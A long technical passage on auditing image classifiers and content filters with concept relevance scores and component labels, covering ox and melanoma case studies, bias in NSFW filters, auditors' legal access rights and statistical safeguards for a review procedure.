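Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe four channels in one layer of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. All four fired for buttons and keys, so a labelling method might well call them all "buttons". In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted towards the answer "remote control", a channel for keyboard keys counted against it, and the fourth channel had no effect. In a photograph of a laptop, the roles were almost reversed. The fourth channel mattered for typewriter keyboards.

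### From activation to relevance

Achtibat and colleagues measure a component's part in one prediction with a relevance score. The calculation starts from the model's score for an answer and works backwards, layer by layer. If component i has activation aᵢ and is connected to component j in the next layer by the weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. It then receives the same share of j's relevance:

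Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to j. Suppose three components feed the score for "ox". The horn component has activation 2 and weight 3, the palm tree component 4 and 0.5, and the grass component 5 and 0. Multiplying activation by weight gives contributions of 6, 2 and 0, so horns receive 75% of the relevance and palm trees 25%. Grass receives none, despite having the highest activation, because its weight is 0. The program then divides the horn component's 6 among the components that fed it, and continues down to the pixels. It can also pass relevance through a single chosen channel to show which parts of the picture that channel responded to.

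In the last layer, a component's contribution is exactly how much the score would fall without it. In earlier layers, relevance only estimates this effect, because later layers may react to the component's removal in ways the estimate doesn't capture. Achtibat and colleagues tested the effect directly by switching off components while the network processed a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and found that these channels had helped the network recognise the safe but weren't necessary.

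Relevance can also change what a component seems to mean. Several of these channels appeared to respond to white strokes, based on the images that activated them most, but the images in which they were most relevant showed written characters.

SemanticLens uses this method to get both its relevance scores and its image crops. For CLIP's vision transformers, *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies a component's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. Switching off sparse-autoencoder features in the order of these scores reduced CLIP's match with the correct class name much faster than switching them off in a random order.

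People can still misread the results. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it, then asked people which was which. With relevance-based explanations, participants recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases where it existed, but also saw it in 27% of cases where it did not.

### The three steps of the audit

Dreyer and colleagues combine relevance scores with SemanticLens's component vectors to audit one class at a time:

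1. The auditor writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, meaning things that often accompany the class in the training pictures but are not part of it. For "ox", the 16 valid concepts included curved horns, hooves and a wide muzzle. The spurious list included savanna, cart and palm tree.
2. The program keeps the components that matter for the class and scores each one against both lists. For "ox", a component had to reach a relevance of 2.8% on at least one test image.
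3. The auditor shows the model images that contain only spurious features and checks how high it scores the class.

The second step uses SemanticLens's usual label score, which is a component's cosine with a concept minus its cosine with an empty text. A component's valid score is its highest label score over all the valid concepts, and its spurious score is the highest over the spurious ones. Suppose a component's highest cosine is 0.21 among the valid concepts, with "curved horns", and 0.27 among the spurious ones, with "palm tree". If its cosine with the empty text is 0.22, its valid score is −0.01 and its spurious score is 0.05, so it counts as spurious. Ideally every relevant component would have a positive valid score and a negative spurious one.

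Because each score is a maximum over a list of concepts, adding concepts can raise the score but never lower it. An auditor who lists 40 spurious concepts and five valid ones will therefore tend to find more spurious components than an auditor with more balanced lists would find in the same network.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) took the third step in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they collected 75 real photographs that showed a spurious feature without the class, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. Two people had to agree on every photograph. They then used AUC to measure how well the model's score for a class separates real pictures of that class from pictures with only the spurious feature. A model that doesn't rely on the feature should reach an AUC of 1.

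### The ox audit

Dreyer and colleagues audited ResNet50v2, the longer-trained of the two networks compared in the previous section. Some of the components relevant to its "ox" decisions matched valid concepts, such as curved horns and short, rough fur. Others matched "palm tree", "cart", "Indian person" and "copyright watermark". These associations come from the training pictures, many of which show palm trees in the background or farmers ploughing with oxen.

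For the image test, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion. When the pictures showed only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the network almost never gave them a higher "ox" score than a picture of a real ox (AUC above 0.98). When the pictures combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five of 1,000 possible answers for more than half of them.

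The labels correctly identified which features mattered, but they gave a poor idea of how much. Each feature added a little to the score, and the error became serious only when several appeared together, so testing one concept at a time would have missed most of it. An auditor who read only the label "palm tree" might have wrongly expected the network to detect oxen in any photo of a tropical beach.

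A comparison with VGG-16 gives better evidence that the labels can predict behaviour. Both networks had relevant components for carts and savanna, but only the ResNet had one for palm trees. Pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart through savanna brought the AUC below 0.9 for both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than the VGG, as predicted from the labels. This is only one successful prediction about one class. The pictures also need checking, because an image generator may add an ox when prompted for a cart.

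### Components that matched nothing on the list

Dreyer and colleagues began the ox audit with an initial list of about 50 terms for body parts, colours, farm work and landscapes. Three relevant components matched none of these terms better than they matched an empty text. The researchers looked at the images that activated these components, saw Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, and added all three to the spurious list.

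The audit therefore depended on a person looking at pictures where the labels were not enough. Without relevance scores, that person would have had no good way to choose three components out of 2,048. In recording this step, Dreyer and colleagues also give the number 179 to two components in the same layer, one for "Indian person" and one for long-furred animals on green grass, a mistake that would matter in a dispute.

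*From What to How* searches for such components with a rule that flags any component with high relevance and a poor match to every expected concept. A second rule, which needs no list of spurious concepts, flags a picture when a component's relevance is more than three standard deviations above its average for the class. With this rule and some manual inspection, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues found over 220 failures in CLIP models. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from text in the picture.

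### Twenty-six more classes

Dreyer and colleagues then examined 26 other ImageNet classes in the same ResNet and found that each had at least one relevant component that did not match a valid concept. Snow was relevant for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver", and a component labelled "Afro-American person" for "steel drum". The last could be a fairness problem if the network recognises the instrument partly by the player's race.

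This result is less damning than it sounds, because a class fails if just one of its relevant components responds to the background, and people also use context to recognise things. The finding is based on relevance scores and was not checked with the image test that showed how weak each single feature was for "ox".

The number of faulty classes also depends partly on the auditor's judgement of what is valid. The list of valid concepts for "red fox" included "running through snow", while snow counted against the network for the shovel, and either choice is defensible.

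Using another method, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) similarly reports that the models it tested relied on plausible concepts more often than implausible ones, but that many decisions mixed the two, as when a model recognised a ship partly by the water around it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also found concepts in vision transformers that were often active together with a class even though the model did not rely on them.

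### A weaker result on VGG-16

The audit was less informative for VGG-16. Many of its components had low scores on both lists, either because they were polysemantic or because they responded to something abstract, such as a silvery grey texture. Relevance was also spread more thinly across its components. The most relevant component for "ox" reached 8.0% on some image, compared with 60.8% in the ResNet.

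Any relevance cutoff works poorly when relevance is spread thinly across many components. If 100 components each supplied 1% of a score, a cutoff of 2.8% would remove all of them and leave nothing to audit. The VGG had fewer spurious labels than the ResNet, yet it also failed the savanna test. A short list of suspicious components may therefore mean only that the components are hard to label. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* found the least plausible reasoning in a VGG.

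### The melanoma audit

Dreyer and colleagues also tried to repair a model after auditing it. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions, using a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs. Ordinary CLIP handles skin lesions poorly, so they built the component vectors with a version trained on skin lesion images.

The valid concepts for melanoma came mostly from dermatologists' ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving) and included a ragged border and a blue-white veil. Another group covered features of harmless moles and other skin diseases. The spurious list contained features known to cause problems in this collection, such as hairs, rulers, plasters, ink marks and reddened skin.

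The network had components for many of the valid concepts, but also for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. According to the relevance scores, red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. This is dangerous because a plaster near a melanoma could make the model more likely to classify the melanoma as "other".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned the network by switching off 40 of the 512 components in the layer before the output, all of which had spurious labels. In the second, they used the labelled components to find and remove the training pictures that contained these artefacts. They then retrained the network while pasting artefacts onto other pictures at random, so that a plaster no longer helped predict the diagnosis.

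Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test pictures. For melanoma, it rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%. The whole test set has 2,533 pictures, only some of which show melanomas, so the gain of 1.4 percentage points represents at most 35 pictures.

The harder test was to add the artefacts to clean pictures. Dreyer and colleagues cut rulers and plasters out of real photographs and pasted them in. To imitate red skin, they blended every pixel with a fixed pink:

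new colour = 0.7 · old colour + 0.3 · pink

Pruning made little difference here. The pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma cases still fell by over 20% when the pictures were reddened. For all three artefacts, only the retrained network was much less sensitive. However, it had been trained on pictures with pasted artefacts, so the test may overstate how well it would handle photographs of skin that really is inflamed.

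### Why pruning left most of the fault in place

Reddening the pictures changed the network's answers, so the weakness suggested by the labels was real. But most of the sensitivity to red remained after the components labelled for it were removed.

One likely reason is that many components carry a little of the same information. Suppose that reddening a picture changes the score by 1.0 through the "red skin" component and by 0.05 through each of 50 others, labeled "smooth border" or "large lesion". The total change is 3.5, so pruning the one component with the suspicious label removes less than a third of it. The labels on the other 50 may be accurate, because they describe the images with the highest activations, and a slight response to redness doesn't show in those images.

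The test may also have measured more than the labelled fault. The red skin component supported "other", so reddening should have produced more "other" answers and raised accuracy on non-melanoma cases. Dreyer and colleagues report that this accuracy fell. Unless their paper confuses the two groups, something else in the network must have responded to the reddening.

The blend could produce this effect in two obvious ways. It reddens both the lesion and the surrounding skin, and the list of valid melanoma concepts includes several combinations of red with other colours. It also reduces every difference between two pixels to 70% of its original size, which lowers the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings. Blending the same pictures with a neutral grey would show how much of the effect comes from lower contrast alone.

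Neuhaus and colleagues got a similar result with a different kind of component. They identified 322 spurious directions in an ImageNet classifier and removed their contribution to the class scores, without retraining. The average AUC on their photographs rose from 0.630 to 0.763, still far from 1. The starting value is low partly because they chose photographs that at least two of four classifiers, including this one, got wrong, but that doesn't explain why so much of the problem remained after the removal.

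Pruning can also do damage. One of the watermark channels that Achtibat and colleagues studied helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so switching it off to fix the watermark problem might harm those classes. The channel's label is the same whether it is a fault in a particular decision or useful to it.

*From What to How* describes a more successful repair, again for melanoma but with a linear classifier on top of a CLIP model. Two of the model's most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds. Reddening the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other cases from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected from the labels. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues then retrained the classifier while randomly shifting the embeddings along a direction derived from one of these components. After retraining, reddening the pictures lowered accuracy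 on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

One labelled component was enough to guide the retraining. An auditor who ignored components with an average relevance below 5% would have missed both of the components, which averaged 4.9% and 2.8%.

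## Could an outside review of an image filter rely on component labels?

The researchers who audited the ox and melanoma models had access to the whole network and could switch off any component. Outside reviewers of image filters usually have much less access, yet they have found serious faults without using component labels. No published review of a filter appears to rely on them. The case for using labels therefore depends on what they add to methods that already work.

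### What three nudity classifiers got wrong

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, which mostly means sexual images. NSFW-CNN is a convolutional network. CLIP-classifier, from LAION, puts a small trained classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. CLIP-distance is Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

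All the test photographs were harmless, so the false positive rate is the share of them that a filter flags. Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown in two collections, GCC and MSCOCO. GCC comes from across the web, and MSCOCO mostly shows everyday scenes. A third collection, with 11,685 pictures without people, served as a control.

| Filter | No people | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
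|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

NSFW-CNN flagged ten of the 11,685 pictures without people, a rate of 0.086%. Leu and colleagues print 0.397% as the rate and 0.086 as the average score, so they probably swapped the two figures. With 0.397%, the filter would seem to flag men in GCC less often than pictures without people.

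The filters flagged women more often than men, although CLIP-distance flagged both at almost the same rate on MSCOCO. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera.

Skin tone mattered less. On GCC, CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of photographs of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of photographs of darker-skinned people. The other two filters also flagged the lighter group at a higher rate, but the darker group had only 1,048 photographs, and NSFW-CNN flagged one of them. Leu and colleagues don't compare skin tones within each gender, so part of the gap could be due to a higher proportion of women in the lighter group.

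Only GCC records age. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of photographs of children under 15, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. CLIP-classifier flagged people aged 15 to 29 most often (12.3%) and flagged 1.2% of the children. The paper's text describes children as the group this filter flagged most often, but its table contradicts that.

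Leu and colleagues mapped the pixels that mattered most to each filter. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which needs the network's internal values. For the other two they used RISE, which needs only queries because it hides random parts of a picture and records how the output changes. The maps often highlighted women's faces. In one photograph, the map for CLIP-classifier highlighted a woman's face, although the man next to her was wearing much less. CLIP-distance also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, with the map centred on the doughnut's hole. Neither of the other filters flagged the pictures that showed only food.

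This comes close to explaining the onion advert without labels. But a pixel map shows only where the filter responded, not what it responded to. When NSFW-CNN flagged people eating, Leu and colleagues could not tell whether open mouths, food or close-up faces were responsible.

The audit also could not measure how often the filter missed unsafe images, because the reviewers had none to test, so a filter that let everything through would have had a perfect score.

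### Comparing filters with each other and with people

Qu and colleagues did include unsafe images in UnsafeBench, so they could measure misses as well as false alarms. They combined the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On sexual images, NudeNet scored 0.624, Stable Diffusion's checker 0.785 and GPT-4V 0.847. On hateful images, the best score was only 0.533, from Q16, while GPT-4V scored 0.423. GPT-4V missed fewer of the hateful images than Q16 (14% compared with 31%) but flagged more of the harmless ones (43% compared with 17%).

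Qu and colleagues also found a cause for some of the errors using queries alone. They noticed that filters trained on real photographs often missed generated pictures that looked like paintings or came in grids. To test this, they took 17 photographs that the filters had classified correctly and made 153 versions, varying the strength of an oil-painting effect or the number of tiles in a grid. The filters generally made more mistakes as either increased. A reviewer who can guess the cause of an error can often test the guess without looking inside the model.

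Later comparisons show that results vary widely between filters. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compares four filters on the same 7.94 million images. Among them, LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of the images, Stable Diffusion's checker 2.43% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, and the best of the three filters tested matched on 89.2%.

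Some of this disagreement is about what a filter should block. *InGuard* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion's checker, Q16, NudeNet and LAION's classifier as still widely deployed, and notes that they target different content. For *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South submitted images they considered harmful, and ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them as safe. But ShieldGemma 2 was scoring only violent, sexual and dangerous content, so it could follow its own rules correctly and still pass an image that was harmful in another way.

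Some errors also occur on clear images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a widely used kind of body-part detector on 300 easily recognisable nude images from each of its sources, and the detector both missed nudity and reported nudity that was not there.

Developers' own figures need an outside check too. Xu and colleagues report 92.0% accuracy for SafeVision on a large dataset they built, and 91.3% on 2,863 images they labelled by hand. They kept an image in the large dataset only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category, which removes many of the borderline pictures that lead to complaints. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* also notes that most existing benchmarks, including UnsafeBench, are limited because they test a filter under a single fixed policy.

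Misses are harder to find in an unlabelled collection. *MONET* (2026), which presents an image dataset, removed 1.19 million pictures that at least one of its detectors had flagged. It then examined the 100 pictures most similar to a few known NSFW images and found nothing harmful. This is reassuring about pictures like those examples, but it provides little evidence about other kinds.

### What would labels add?

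A label could suggest a reason for an error pattern that pixel maps leave unexplained. But in Leu and colleagues' audit, CLIP-classifier flagged women in GCC 28 times as often as men, while CLIP-distance flagged them only 1.3 times as often. Both use a frozen CLIP encoder of the same design. If the encoders also have the same weights, which seems likely, their components and labels are identical, so the labels alone can't explain why the gender gaps differ so much.

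The reviewer would have to find out which components CLIP-classifier relies on when it flags a woman's photograph, and then read their labels. If the labels were "long hair", "lipstick" and "close-up portrait", the reviewer could predict that the filter will also flag men with long hair, and test this with matched photographs. Leu and colleagues had noticed that the filters flagged few men, and that many of those men had traits people associate with women. With labels, the reviewer could turn that impression into several separate predictions.

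Searching labels can also reveal components that nobody suspected. When Dreyer and colleagues searched an ImageNet classifier for "person", the closest matches included a component for hijabs and one for dark skin. They don't consider such components a fault in themselves, since a model may need to recognise many kinds of people. But a reviewer who found them in an image filter would want to know whether they affect its decisions. *ESSI* (2026) aims to make such searches more efficient for the sparse-autoencoder features of a vision model.

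A search that finds no matching component is less informative, because the information could be spread over many components that each score below the cutoff. Dreyer and colleagues found no component for two breeds of cattle, Angus and Hereford, and took this as a gap in the model's knowledge. By the same reasoning, a filter without a component for a hate symbol should miss that symbol, but a reviewer can check this more easily by showing the filter pictures of it. Qu and colleagues tested filters this way and found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V let through, some of them showing swastika tattoos.

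*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) is the closest published work to a label-based review of a filter. It presents a method that splits CLIP's weights into directions and describes each one in words. A language model then scores the directions against seven unsafe categories, including hate, violence and sexual content. The method removes directions that score 4 or more and reverses the effect of those that score 3. It is meant to make image search safer, and the work involved no outside reviewer. A filter built on the same encoder might need those same directions to recognise what it should block.

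### Why filters are harder to label than animal classifiers

A reviewer can describe what an ox looks like, but the images that UnsafeBench defines as hateful have no shape or colour in common. They include hateful symbols, negative stereotypes and comparisons of groups of people to animals or objects. Even if a component responds reliably to swastikas, its response may not show whether an image breaks the policy, which could, for example, forbid the symbol in a tattoo and allow it in a history lesson.

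The reviewer therefore has to translate the policy into a list of visible things before labelling, and different reviewers will write different lists. People disagree even about less abstract terms. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that what counts as "NSFW" varies considerably from person to person. Using an ordinary word list instead doesn't solve the problem. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, CLIP-Dissect assigned labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", which would give a reviewer of a nudity filter almost nothing to test.

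A label can also share the filter's bias if both depend on CLIP. A CLIP-based method might label a component "sexy" when it responds to any woman's face, and that label would make the filter's mistake seem justified. The people who check such labels should include some who might see the pictures differently.

The reviewer may also not be allowed to hold the images that matter most. Suppose a component responds to nudity, but the probing dataset contains only harmless photographs. The images that activate it most might be of babies in the bath, and the label would be "baby". This label could predict the component's responses quite well on other harmless photographs, so testing it on more of them would not reveal the mistake.

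The reviewer can usually obtain suitable images of adult nudity lawfully. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in most countries, and Qu and colleagues kept them out of UnsafeBench. An authorised body could run such images through the filter and return only the activations. The reviewer could add some lawful pictures to the batch and check that their activations match earlier results. The reviewer could also label components from the weights alone, as in *From Weights to Concepts*, which requires no probing images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to assess whether someone has specialised an image generator for sexual images of children without generating any such images.

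### Is it enough to send pictures and read the verdicts?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access includes the weights, all activations and the ability to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

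One of their arguments applies directly to image filters. An auditor who can only query a whole platform can't study the filter separately from everything around it. If the platform rejects the onion photograph, the auditor can't tell whether an image classifier, a match with a known picture or a rule about the text caused the rejection.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a limited number of queries can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. They hope that understanding a model's internal workings will provide evidence that a failure is absent. This is a weak argument for component labels in their present form, because a typical label predicts only a small part of its component's activation, and the rest could contain the failure the reviewer hopes to rule out.

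*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes the best case for auditing a system through queries. Outputs are harder to dispute than internal evidence because they clearly come from the system being audited. An auditor can also run the same test on filters with completely different designs and repeat it after every update, whereas a finding about a component may apply to only one version of the model.

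The two papers disagree less than a reader might expect from their titles. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum and accept that it can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test and asking what access is needed to test the hypothesis. Queries are enough to test whether the filter flags women and men equally often, but testing whether it flags women because it responds to lipstick is much easier with internal access.

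Most methods for labelling a component need only its activations on the reviewer's images, which the company could compute and send without sharing the full weights. But to switch the component off, somebody has to run an altered copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement for this in which the reviewer sends programs to the company's server but can't copy the weights. The reviewer could develop the programs on a mock model first. Or the reviewer could work at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do.

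These arrangements are still unusual. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only query access to leading AI systems, and the developer decides whether to grant it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more secretive. Query access can also be slow. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial text moderation services, computing explanations for two of them took two weeks of continuous requests. A company could easily change its filter in that time.

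### What may a reviewer demand by law?

The answer depends mostly on who appointed the reviewer. None of the three main laws for platforms in the EU and the UK mentions component labels, and regulators have the strongest powers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The platform hires and pays the auditor. Article 37 entitles the auditor to "all relevant data", access to the premises and answers to questions. An auditor could argue that a filter's activations are relevant, because platforms must apply their content rules objectively and with regard to users' rights. The platform could reply that error rates are enough to check this. The maximum fine for breaking the Act is 6% of yearly worldwide turnover, according to Cen and Alur, so a platform has good reason not to refuse openly.

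The European Commission can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and can order access to them. It can also appoint outside experts to help, and they would be in the best position to label a filter's components.

Independent researchers can apply for data under Article 40 if they are studying risks to society, but the platform may ask the authorities to change the request to protect trade secrets. If the platform removes a user's picture, it must give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must disclose any use of automated tools in that statement, but it need not explain which part of the filter responded to the picture.

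The EU's AI Act is of limited use here. It requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation. If a filter is built on a general-purpose model, the Commission may evaluate that model through an interface or other technical means and may appoint independent experts to do so, but a private reviewer can't invoke these powers.

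In the UK, the Online Safety Act gives the main powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can demand information, observe a service's algorithms remotely and see the results of tests. It can also commission a report from a "skilled person", whom the company must assist. A specialist in component labels could fill this role. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations giving independent researchers a right of access.

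A reviewer without a regulator's backing will therefore usually need the company's consent. In that case, the two should agree before the work begins that the reviewer will have access to activations and the right to run altered copies of the model.

### Twenty false hits in one search

Suppose the reviewer searches the 2,048 components of one ResNet layer for "bare skin" and counts every component above a similarity cutoff as a hit. Suppose also that none of the components has anything to do with skin, but each has a 1% chance of passing the cutoff. The expected number of hits is

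0.01 × 2,048 ≈ 20

All 20 components that seem to detect bare skin would be false hits, though a list that long looks like strong evidence. If the layer also contained five real skin components and the search found them all, only about one hit in five would be real. A search for 30 different terms would return about 600 false hits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this kind of error to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper cites similar results from AI, including features that looked meaningful in networks with random weights.

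To keep the chance of any false hit below 5%, the reviewer would need a stricter cutoff that only about one in 41,000 unrelated components passes, but this could also exclude most of the real matches. Keeping the loose cutoff and testing every hit on new images may work better. If 5% of the false hits pass the second test, about one of the 20 remains.

In practice the reviewer won't know that the false-hit rate is 1%, but can estimate it by running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. This comparison may be too easy, since such a network has learned nothing. A harder one is the random rotation that Bau and colleagues used, which keeps everything the network has learned. If the search returns 25 hits for the real components and 20 for the rotated ones, the reviewer has little reason to believe any particular hit.

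### Will ten labels all come back?

Suppose a review relies on ten labels, and each has a probability of 0.67 of recurring when somebody repeats the labelling on resampled images. This is about the average for CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 in Yan and colleagues' experiments. If the labels recur independently, the probability that all ten recur is

0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.018

The company's engineers would therefore reproduce all ten labels in only about 2% of their attempts, and six or seven on average. They could truthfully report that the reviewer's list had failed to replicate, even if neither side had made a mistake.

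The 2% figure assumes that the labels change independently, but a resample that happens to omit many pictures of faces could change several at once. If all ten labels always changed together, the full list would recur 67% of the time. It would recur less than 2% of the time if the labels were independent but some were more stable than others, with the same average.

Reporting a set of labels for each component improves the odds considerably. If each set covers 95% of runs, all ten labels from a new run will fall within their sets about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). That is still far from certain, so the review should say in advance how many mismatches would count against it and avoid any conclusion that depends on all ten labels at once.

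### A procedure for the review

These results suggest an order of work in which labels provide hypotheses and the filter's behaviour decides between them:

1. Before seeing any labels, the reviewer records the exact version of the model, the probing images, the vocabulary, the labelling tools with their random seeds, and all cutoffs. The reviewer deposits this plan with the regulator or another third party, and sets aside some images for later tests.
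2. The reviewer measures the filter's errors with ordinary queries and states which pattern needs explaining.
3. The reviewer selects components by how much they contribute to the disputed verdicts, and only then reads their labels. This prevents an alarming name from deciding what gets attention.
4. The reviewer repeats the labelling on resampled images and reports a set of labels for each component, with the number of runs that produced each one. A second run with a different image-text model shows which labels depend on the first.
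5. The reviewer tests the labels on the images set aside, including near misses such as eggs for a component labelled "onion", and runs the same test on a control network.
6. The reviewer predicts the filter's verdicts on new or edited pictures, then checks them. If the company allows it, the reviewer also switches the components off and compares the result with switching off others at random.
7. The reviewer states how many of the selected components have no usable label and how much of the verdict they account for.

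The sixth step matters most because an owner can alter a model so that its labels mislead a reviewer. This step also protects the company against an honest reviewer's mistakes. The switching test shouldn't replace the predictions, because the model in the melanoma audit kept most of its sensitivity to red after the components labelled for red were removed.

Suppose a filter blocks 6% of harmless portraits of women and 1% of harmless portraits of men. One component contributes strongly to the blocked portraits, and 100 labelling runs produce "lipstick" 58 times, "mouth" 31 times, "portrait" 7 times and other words 4 times. The reviewer takes 200 new portraits that the filter passes and makes two edited copies of each, one with lipstick added and one with a scarf of the same red. If the filter blocks 30 of the copies with lipstick and 4 of those with a scarf, lipstick causes some of the filter's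 errors, whichever label best fits the component. If it blocks about 30 of each, the colour red is a better explanation, and the reviewer should not report the label as a finding.

The last step keeps the reviewer from claiming too much. Suppose 40 components together supply 90% of the score for the blocked portraits, but only 14 of them, supplying 35% of the score, have labels that passed the tests. The reviewer can then explain only that 35%. A company disputing the review will look first at the other 26 components, so the report should give their number and share of the score next to the main finding.
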